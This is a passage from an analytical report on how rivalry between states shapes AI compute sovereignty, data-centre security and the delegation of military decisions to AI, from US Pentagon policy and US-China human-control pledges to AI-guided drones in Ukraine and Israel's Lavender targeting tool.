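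The policy is expensive for China, since Huawei's leading system costs more and uses far more power than Nvidia's. Rivalry is only part of the motive, because the policy also protects Chinese companies from competition and makes it easier for the government to monitor what its citizens do online. The American rule on remote access shows the policy's limits, since the rule would be pointless if Chinese companies did not want to rent American chips abroad.

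The European Union depends on the United States, an ally rather than a rival, and its measures are milder. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that all major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. In 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to support up to five very large sites for training AI. Most of the chips would probably still be American. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier for customers to change cloud providers and requires providers to guard non-personal data against unlawful access by foreign governments.

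France is stricter with sensitive government data. To obtain its SecNumCloud security certificate, a cloud provider must be protected from non-European laws, and non-European shareholders may together hold at most 39% of it. The French defence company Thales therefore set up a firm, S3NS, that runs Google's cloud software in French data centres. Because Google does not operate the service, it could not easily hand over data to the US government, but it could stop sending software updates if that government ordered it to.

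Frazier would describe the French solution as weak AI sovereignty, in which a country lets trusted allies control some of what it needs. A country with strong sovereignty supplies everything itself. He expects most countries to move towards the strong form, because dependence becomes harder to accept as AI grows more important. Some are trying, but few have the chips, money and specialists they would need. So far, even the EU's plans mostly reduce its dependence on American operators, not on American hardware.

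### The Gulf agreements

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have money and energy but no advanced chip industry, while American companies need places to build data centres. President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025 produced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati company G42. According to the White House, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, to prevent chips from reaching unauthorised users, and to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. According to press reports, G42 would get about a fifth of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and American companies would get the rest.

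Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with the United States in November 2025. The Commerce Department then let the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions. Washington still controls further deliveries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that under the November 2026 rule, shipments to the UAE need a licence unless only preapproved companies take part.

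Supporters of the agreements in the Trump administration argued that the Gulf states would otherwise buy from Huawei. If American companies run most of the chips, Washington also keeps some control over them through the nationality principle. The argument about Huawei depends on the company having had chips to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for China. On that estimate, Huawei could not have replaced the American chips in the short run, though it might later.

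Critics feared that chips or access to them would leak to China, and that the United States was moving a vital industry to countries it did not control. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that authoritarian states could use AI for repression and military power, and are more likely to hide failures, which raises the risk of accidents. Their warning applies more to a government that controls its own AI than to one that rents land to Microsoft. But in a crisis, the host could cut off the power, whatever the contract says. There was much less debate about whether a third state might attack the sites.

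### The Iranian strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The most direct evidence comes from AWS, which first mentioned only "objects" that had caused sparks and fire, but the next day attributed the damage to drones in a statement reproduced in W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). Drones directly struck two sites in the UAE, and another exploded close to the third, in Bahrain. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) adds that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and that water from firefighting caused further damage.

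Iran's motive is less certain. Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). AWS declined to comment. The American military runs some of its work on AWS, but there is no public evidence that it used these sites or that the strikes affected it. Two direct hits on separate buildings suggest that Iran was aiming at them. The people known to have been affected were mostly users of banks, payment systems and delivery apps.

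AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones, so that the others can take over if one fails. The zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other, which is usually far enough apart to stop a fire or power cut from affecting more than one, but not a drone campaign. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes took two of the three zones in the UAE offline.

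The disruption proved lasting, although AP had described it in the first days as local and limited. Further drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region later in the war, and in July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). In a September update quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones. Most customers had resumed work in other regions using backups or data they could still copy.

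Governments that forbid copies of important data abroad protect it from foreign courts but make it easier for a foreign air force to destroy. The strikes also show that a country hosting a data centre can become a target for the operator's enemies. Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 possible targets in March, including American technology companies and G42. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened governments and funds that give money, land or energy to AI companies "aiding invasions", as EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports.

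Work continued on projects worth more than $100 billion, according to EnterpriseAM, despite higher insurance costs and some delays. The UAE is considering spreading the Abu Dhabi campus across the country, and officials have mentioned underground data centres. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, has suggested missile defences for data centres in the region. But by September OpenAI, which planned to use a fifth of the campus, had still not signed a lease. The war may not be the only reason, since OpenAI also abandoned an expansion in Texas.

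### What governments keep and what they tolerate

A foreign company that runs a data centre is not necessarily a rival. For secret military and intelligence work, governments are strict about where the data centre is but often not about who runs it. Australia has hired the American company AWS to build data centres for top-secret information, on condition that they are in Australia. The US Defense Department normally requires cloud providers to keep its data on American territory. In 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China, supervised by Americans, to help maintain the department's systems. The location rule had not prevented remote access from the country the department feared most. The department ended the practice.

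Governments also store vital civilian records abroad if they fear invasion more than foreign courts. Estonia, which borders Russia, keeps copies of important state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg that has protections similar to an embassy's. Ukraine required much of its government data to stay in the country until it changed the law a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. It then moved large amounts of data to foreign clouds, including AWS. Both countries used foreign hosts to protect their data from Russia, their rival.

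The objection is much weaker for ordinary business. Chinese companies rent American chips abroad, and Norway and Saudi Arabia have let in both American and Chinese operators. If a foreign state cuts off a shopping app, its owner can usually move to another provider. A council can usually do the same with a building permit tool if it keeps enough staff to work without the tool for a few weeks.

This evidence better supports the narrower claim that governments avoid depending on a rival for work that they could not interrupt or that would reveal secrets, and accept allied operators and American chips for almost everything else. Some governments would insist on local data centres even without a rival, to protect privacy, help domestic companies or watch their own citizens.

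This caution can slow the delegation of decisions to AI. A small state that wants AI for its air defences but has no data centre it trusts can wait, use a weaker model on its own machines or rely on an ally. If it waits, rivalry between states has delayed delegation, although it is expected to speed it up. The United States and China face this problem less than other states, because they have the most compute of their own.

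## What military strategies, budgets and US-Chinese statements say

The United States and China, which depend least on other states for compute, have both published some of their plans for using AI in war. The American texts are the most useful because they include a stated motive, deadlines and budget requests.

### Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, sent commanders and senior officials a six-page AI strategy. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, aims to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy was one of three coordinated memoranda that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

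Hegseth argues that private companies are improving AI quickly and that the US military leads its adversaries in using it. He says the military must build on that lead by adopting new models and learning from them faster than the enemy can adapt. Military AI will therefore be a race "for the foreseeable future", he says, and "speed wins". His order relies on much the same reasoning that Kulveit and colleagues gave as a warning in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The public text refers only to "adversaries" and "the enemy", without naming China or Russia, but it has a classified annex.

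Hegseth writes in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." If he means "alignment" as AI researchers use the word, he is prepared to use systems that do not always do what people intend. But he doesn't define the word, and elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" for policies that fit together, so he may have meant only that offices should stop waiting for everyone to agree.

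On the first reading, Hegseth is claiming that the loss from being left behind (l in the earlier two-state example) is larger than the harm from a system's own errors (c). He estimates neither, and he applies the claim to the whole department, although an error in a target list is far more harmful than an error in a travel booking.

Seven "pace-setting projects" are meant to show how the strategy works. Each project has a single leader, and its intended users had six months to give a first demonstration. The table's last column is a judgement based on Hegseth's short descriptions.

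| Project | What Hegseth wants | Delegation or adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Network | AI agents for battle management and decision support, up to "kill chain execution" | Closest to delegation |
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI | Could include delegation |
| Enterprise Agents | A method for building agents that do office work | Could delegate administrative decisions |
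| Project Grant | Deterrence through "dynamic pressure" | Too vague to classify |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster and better simulations | Adoption |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence turned into weapons "in hours not years" | Adoption |
| GenAI.mil | Leading AI models for three million staff | Adoption |

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. An agent in that chain might choose the target, or it might only collect the documents an officer needs to choose one. The term "decision support" implies that the agent only helps the officer choose, but as PlanAssist shows, a system that drafts the decision can leave its human user with little to do.

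Most of the memorandum is about adoption, such as data catalogues, hiring, computing capacity and software that the department can replace piece by piece. Some of these orders could encourage delegation. Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which gives testers little time. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use each AI system and how it affects their missions, and exercises that leave out AI may lose funding. A commander who wants to protect a budget therefore has reason to use AI for more tasks. Hegseth names no measure of how often human reviewers catch mistakes.

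He also lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", a condition at the centre of the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The memorandum contains no passage on who must approve a strike.

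### A targeting doctrine that cites the enemy's AI

Three months later, in April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedure by which American forces decide what to fire at. The document, which the Pentagon did not release, deals with delegation more directly. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its report. A chapter on the future anticipates a change from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

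This is unusually direct evidence that rivalry drives delegation, since a military planning document gives the enemy's progress as a reason to remove people from decisions. That removal is still only a forecast. The same doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for what they strike. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That can be true today even if the forecast proves right, and how much human control it implies depends on which decisions count as critical.

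A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision took several years and drew on exercises and wargames. If so, some of the thinking behind it is older than Hegseth's memorandum, and a change of secretary might not reverse it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, but designers must make sure that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, a phrase First Amendment Watch quotes from the Congressional Research Service. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A sailor who switches on a gun that shoots down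 missiles by itself arguably exercises judgment, because the sailor decides when and where the gun may fire.

The directive works mainly through testing and approval. Developers must show that a weapon functions as expected against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials must approve most lethal autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some supervised systems that defend ships or bases against very fast or very large attacks are exempt. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need.

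On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons as part of NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from cautious governance to speed of adoption. NDTV reports that the Pentagon had 90 days to make the update, which set the deadline at 3 September. Four weeks after that deadline, Hegseth gave a speech on autonomous warfare. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) covers the speech and mentions no new directive, which is weak evidence that the revision was late.

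It is also unclear what a revision would change. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) says it could transform the American approach to warfare with AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says NSPM-11 itself leaves accountability with the military chain of command, not outside regulators.

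In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing requirement of human judgement and the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the military would have to keep records of how the weapon selected targets. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not in a statute, so it could not waive the review if the bill became law.

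The same bill tells the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The office that would have to test the weapons faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut. By late July the House had passed its own version of the defence bill, but the Senate had failed to open debate on its version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

### The $55 billion request

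The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is a Pentagon office that develops, tests and fields large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems. It received $225 million for fiscal year 2026. The administration requested about $55 billion for 2027, more than 240 times as much. The 2027 figure covers purchases, research, training and maintenance across the armed services, according to Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones*, so the comparison exaggerates the office's growth. The total also doesn't separate money for drones that choose their own targets from money for drones that people steer.

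Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, raised the increase at a hearing on 19 May 2026. According to The Cipher Brief, she said the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace Directive 3000.09 was not designed for. She asked Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whether the department had reviewed its rules. Michael answered that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing what adversaries could now do and, in part, the lessons of the war with Iran.

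Michael gave two examples. One is an interceptor in space that would hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile could release decoys. That leaves a person almost no time to decide. The other is a drone that finds mines in the Strait of Hormuz. The navy needs it because an enemy lays mines, but an operator could take a few minutes to approve each explosion, since better AI on the other side wouldn't make a mine any faster. A military can therefore need an autonomous machine to counter an enemy and still leave the decision to a person.

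By late November 2026 Congress had not settled the group's budget. The administration wanted to fund most of it through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain spending by simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists $53.6 billion for drone production in a proposed $350 billion reconciliation package. Lawmakers had not advanced that package, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for 2027 defense*. Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA* reports that in July the House adopted a blueprint with only $60 billion more for defence. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, though Hegseth had said he would pursue the full sum whatever the result.

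That left the regular spending bills to fund the group. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion in June, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*, and Senate appropriators proposed $3 billion in November. The Senate proposal is about thirteen times the group's 2026 budget but about a twentieth of the request. Both chambers still had to agree on a final bill, and temporary funding was due to expire on 11 December.

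The appropriators' stated objections were about budgeting. House members called the use of reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", and the senators wanted steady annual funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to justify its spending. So the senators shared the administration's view of the danger but offered a small fraction of the money it wanted for this purpose.

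The Pentagon has begun to build a permanent organisation for autonomous warfare. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He argued that the purchasing system could not keep up with changes on the battlefield, and cited Ukraine as a lesson in rapid adaptation, Military Times reports. An internal memo two months later set deadlines for the new command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate's draft bill would also authorise a command for autonomous systems. Once the command exists, its officers' careers will depend on autonomous weapons, and they will probably defend the budget even if relations with China improve.

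### What China has published

China's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, says that war is moving towards "intelligent warfare". It accuses the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority" and warns that China could suffer a technological surprise or fall a generation behind. It also admits that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) lags far behind the world's leading militaries, and it treats modernisation as a way to catch up, whereas Hegseth argues for speed to keep a lead.

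Chinese officers have written more openly about removing people from decisions. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study of Chinese-language military writing, found PLA authors who expected combat to become too fast for human minds. Some thought people would then have to withdraw from parts of the decision process. The study also showed how closely these authors followed American military plans, so each army was partly learning about future war from the other.

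Others in China are less confident. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Sam Bresnick (2024) examined 59 Chinese journal articles and found many doubts about the data, networks and reliability of military AI. Some authors also worried that it could escalate a crisis. Journal articles are not orders, and officers may write them to win promotion or research money. But an army that thinks its rival's AI is dangerous and its own unreliable has less reason to delegate decisions to AI than the rhetoric about a race implies.

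The PLA also has a motive for handing decisions to AI that would exist without the United States. Its own press has criticised officers for the "five incapables": being unable to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Software that recommends decisions could make up for weak commanders. But the Communist Party has reason to be careful with such software, because the Party controls the army by appointing, watching and dismissing people.

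China's diplomats officially support human control. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the government called on states to keep weapons under human control and asked major powers not to seek absolute military advantage. A paper that China submitted to UN talks in 2022 is more precise. It distinguishes acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, which have at least these five characteristics:

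1. They carry enough force to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
5. They learn by themselves and can develop abilities beyond what people expected.

China would prohibit the unacceptable kind, but if a weapon must have all five characteristics to count, the prohibition covers almost nothing. A drone that searches for soldiers and kills them without approval would not be covered if an operator could call it back. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so China would give up very little.

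Much less is public about China's spending than about America's. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy studied 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and estimated annual spending at more than $1.6 billion. Autonomous vehicles made up the largest group, and few contracts were for command and control. The estimate is old and leaves out secret purchases. It also covers actual purchases, so it is not comparable to a $55 billion request that Congress has mostly not funded.

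### What Russia has published

Russia's 2014 military doctrine lists uncrewed vehicles, robotic weapons and more automated command among the features of modern war, without attributing them to any one opponent. In 2017, President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that it would be undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly.

In papers for the UN talks, Russian officials accept that people should keep control of autonomous weapons and be able to switch them off. But they want each state to choose the form of control, and argue direct control by an operator is only one option. They also consider existing international law sufficient. Russia's stated policy would therefore allow nearly any degree of delegation, as long as a commander remained responsible. Directive 3000.09 also leaves the level of control open, but it requires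 officials to review most autonomous weapons before the military can use them.

### What officials gain by citing a rival

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump claims that America's competitors use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, and that past bureaucracy slowed the United States down. Chinese officials accuse Washington of seeking absolute superiority and call for restraint. Each government presents its own programme as a response to the other's behaviour. One would expect this in a security dilemma, but also from two governments that wanted the weapons anyway and needed an excuse.

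The 240-fold increase in US funding in one year owes a lot to real enemies, but less clearly to competition over AI. China's AI cannot have become 240 times more dangerous in that time. But officials did see Iranian drones force the United States and its allies to use expensive interceptors against cheap aircraft, which Fox News reports as a growing "math problem" for the Pentagon. A government could conclude from this that it needs many cheap drones without believing that it is in a race to automate decisions.

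American policy has also been inconsistent. At the May hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, said she could not understand why the administration was selling Nvidia chips to China if winning was so important. Michael replied that selling older chips might make Chinese companies dependent on American technology and slow China's own chip industry. The Cipher Brief quotes him as calling this a debate within the industry. The sales suggest that officials weigh their fear of China against commercial interests, though they don't prove that the fear is insincere.

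The targeting doctrine is somewhat better evidence of motive than the budget request. It was written for officers who plan strikes, and the Pentagon did not publish it, so its writers had less to gain from frightening Congress. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, Elise Annett of the National Defense University argues that the emphasis on fast decisions also makes agreement with other countries on common norms a lower priority.

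### Promises between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have nevertheless made some promises about human control.

| Date | What they promised | Who confirmed it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | Very little, because nuclear command systems are secret |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | Both for the dialogue; the United States announced the channel | Whether meetings take place and someone answers |
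| November 2026 | Humans will take part in military decisions that involve AI | Only the US Treasury secretary | Nothing specific without a published text |

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the nuclear statement at a meeting in Lima. The White House published the wording and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). It was a political statement without inspections or penalties. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not how much AI may contribute to the warning on which a president acts. The Soviet Perimeter system would probably have complied, because duty officers in a bunker made the final decision.

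A state could make such a promise more credible by explaining how its launch procedures work, but that would help an enemy disable them. Compliance with the American bill against nuclear launch decisions by AI would be easier to verify, because a law is public and Congress can question the officers who have to obey it. China has no comparable independent check.

The September 2026 dialogue followed another summit. Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the American announcement, which used "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. China's statement referred only to a dialogue on AI. Talks and an incident channel do not limit any weapon. They could reduce the chance that one side mistakes a malfunction for an attack, but only if both sides use the channel in a crisis. China's defence minister declined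 a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

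These versions differ greatly. Suppose a general orders an attack on a naval base and sends 500 drones, each of which picks its own target. The attack satisfies Bessent's last version because a human launched the operation, but it probably violates the first because no human takes part in the drones' 500 decisions. The last version would also permit the "completely autonomous systems" in the American targeting doctrine and most weapons that China calls acceptable, so if the leaders agreed to that version, neither army has to change its plans.

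Trump himself spoke only of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* adds that Bessent left it unclear whether there was a written mechanism or a timetable for more talks. A matching rule in the revised Directive 3000.09 or in published Chinese regulations would be a useful early sign that the understanding is being put into practice.

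Bessent denied that the understanding had anything to do with competition and said that the United States "must stay ahead". Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", which is close to what Putin had said nine years earlier. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to American chips. The two governments evidently think that they can compete over AI in general and still agree on who decides to start a war. In the models described earlier, this is plausible if an accident would harm both sides and neither side gains much by removing the last human from the decision. Those conditions are more likely to hold for a nuclear launch than for missile defence.

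### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts in Geneva has been drafting elements of a possible agreement and is due to report to a review conference in November 2026. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. But the group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result.

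In November 2025, 156 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution that called for the Geneva group to complete its work with a view to future negotiations. Five states voted against it, including Russia and the United States, though the United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries endorsed principles for responsible use, but the United States and China did not.

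The United States changed its position while the Trump administration was removing its own restrictions on AI, so fear of rivals may not be the only reason. A government that wants fewer rules at home has reason to oppose international ones too. Russia had resisted a treaty for years, including when the United States was more supportive.

Even a treaty with clear limits would be hard to verify, since an army can delegate more decisions to AI by changing a setting. The records of target selection that the Senate bill requires could help after an attack, but few armies would show them to a rival. Supporters could leave the consensus process and negotiate a treaty without the main military powers, as other countries did with the 1997 landmine ban, which the United States, Russia and China never joined.

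## What armed forces have handed to AI in recent wars

Armed forces in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran have handed different parts of an attack to AI, and for different reasons. The Israeli military disputes much of what its own officers have said about Gaza.

| War | What AI does | What a person still does | Main pressure to use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine and Russia | Steers some drones in the last stretch of flight | Picks the target | Enemy jamming |
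| Israel in Gaza | Suggests buildings, and reportedly people, to attack | Approves each target, by one officer's account in 20 seconds | More potential targets than staff could examine |
| United States in Iran | Finds possible targets and matches them with weapons | Approves each strike | More data than analysts could read |

### How jamming cuts off a drone pilot

The most common strike weapon in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft with a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot watches the video through goggles and steers by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. Soldiers usually put jammers near whatever they want to protect, so as the drone approaches, the noise gets stronger and the distant pilot's signal gets weaker. The pilot therefore tends to lose control just before the drone reaches its target.

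Better radios were one remedy for jamming. In 2022 Russian jamming defeated drones from the American company Skydio because they used fixed frequencies, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Skydio then built a model that was harder to jam, and another supplier, Quantum Systems, used radios that switch to a free frequency. These radios keep the pilot in control, but the enemy can respond by jamming more frequencies.

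On-board guidance can steer a drone to its target even if the radio link fails. The pilot flies the drone until the target appears on the screen and then selects it. A small computer on the drone finds the target again in each new picture and steers towards it. Early versions followed a patch of pixels and could lose a vehicle that drove into the shade. Newer ones recognise the vehicle itself, according to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, which puts the price of one such module at about $70. Jammers can also block satellite navigation, and some drones get round this by comparing camera images with stored satellite images, as IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* explains.

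Both armies developed this kind of guidance at about the same time. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* gives dates for the early demonstrations, and Trench Art, a military affairs publication, describes the technology's later spread in Ukraine.

| Date | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Jams drones that use fixed frequencies | Gets drones with better radios from its suppliers over the next two years |
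| March 2024 | | Demonstrates drones that recognise targets by camera |
| June 2024 | Presents and tests the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on its target | |
| July 2024 | Has cut most Ukrainian FPV units' hit rates to 30–50%, mainly by jamming | Expects about 80% with AI |
| 2024 as a whole | | Orders about 10,000 AI-guided drones out of nearly 2 million |
| May 2025 | Announces serial production of the Tyuvik | |
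| 2025 | | Uses AI guidance on FPV drones on a large scale |
| 2026 | | Extends it to fixed-wing drones with a longer range |

Ukraine's use of AI guidance to counter the jamming of its drones is the clearest known case of an enemy's move pushing an army to hand a task to a machine. But the shift took time. In 2024, when jamming was already the main reason drones missed their targets, less than 0.5% of the drones Ukraine ordered were known to have AI guidance. Breaking Defense (2025) notes that the true number may have been higher.

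Jamming forced both armies to change their drones, but they could do so without AI. From 2024 Russia, and later Ukraine, used drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the picture and the pilot's commands, and a jammer cannot affect it. It adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag on trees, but the pilot stays in control until the drone hits.

### How much does on-board guidance help?

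The hit rates for July 2024 come from a Ukrainian official who spoke to Reuters. The Christian Science Monitor quotes him as saying new pilots hit their targets as little as 10% of the time. CSIS reports that on-board guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so an attack needs one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's success rate had risen from 20% to 80% with his products, though he called the results preliminary.

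These sources agree on a success rate of about 80%, but they may not be independent. CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who want to sell their modules. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS paper, told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing is behind much of the talk about AI in drones. The gain also depends on how often a unit's pilots hit their targets without guidance. A unit that goes from 20% to 80% needs a quarter as many drones per hit, while one that starts at 50% still needs more than half as many. Guidance probably helps a lot, especially new pilots, but nobody has published a test comparing similar units with and without it.

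### Do drones choose their own targets?

With the usual kind of on-board guidance, a drone's pilot chooses the target and the computer only steers. If the connection fails, the pilot can no longer call off the attack when a civilian appears or a soldier surrenders. Breaking Defense puts the self-guided stretch at 100 to 1,000 metres, which takes 4 to 36 seconds at 100 kilometres per hour. Missiles that guide themselves after launch have worked this way for decades.

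The Ukrainian company ZIR makes a module that detects soldiers, cars and tanks by itself from a kilometre away. According to CSIS, a crew can load a mission that sends the drone to find and attack targets within a set area without radio contact. A drone used in that way would be an autonomous weapon. But CSIS found that Ukrainian forces left the decision to attack to people, and that the technology was not yet good enough for drones to fight on their own.

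The evidence about Russia is mixed. The Tyuvik's developers say an operator picks its targets. But *US, China race to build AI weapons* (Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, 2026) reports that two American officials told the New York Times that Russia was building Lancet drones that can circle and choose targets themselves. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said it had examined a Russian drone, the V2U, that carried an Nvidia processor and could search for and select targets. Wreckage is better evidence of which parts a drone contains than of what its software did in flight, and the Ukrainian service had reason to make Russian weapons look both alarming and dependent on Western chips.

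Armies also have selfish reasons not to let drones choose targets. Bondar says the software can tell a tank from a person but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. A drone that chose its own targets near the front could kill the crew that launched it. Ukraine is also unlikely to let its long-range drones choose targets, because they spend much of their flight over Russian cities. In the two-state model's terms, the harm from a system's own errors is still too high for most uses.

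Interceptors, which shoot down other drones, are a likely exception. Russia has begun to make its Shahed-type attack drones able to dodge, and software can react to a sudden turn faster than a remote pilot watching delayed video. A wrong choice in the air is also less likely to kill anyone. But Azhnyuk said that most Ukrainian interceptors still had no AI.

### What Israeli officers say about Lavender

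The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used at least two software tools to prepare attacks in Gaza. One, called the Gospel or Habsora, suggests buildings and other objects to attack. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the IDF said publicly two months into the war that they were using AI to select many targets in real time and that the Gospel helped reduce civilian casualties. By then the IDF had struck more than 22,000 targets.

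The other tool, Lavender, deals with people, and what it does is disputed. The main allegations come from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets. They said Lavender learned the habits of known militants from surveillance data and then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. People above a certain score became potential targets. At its peak the list contained about 37,000 names, most of them suspected junior members of Hamas.

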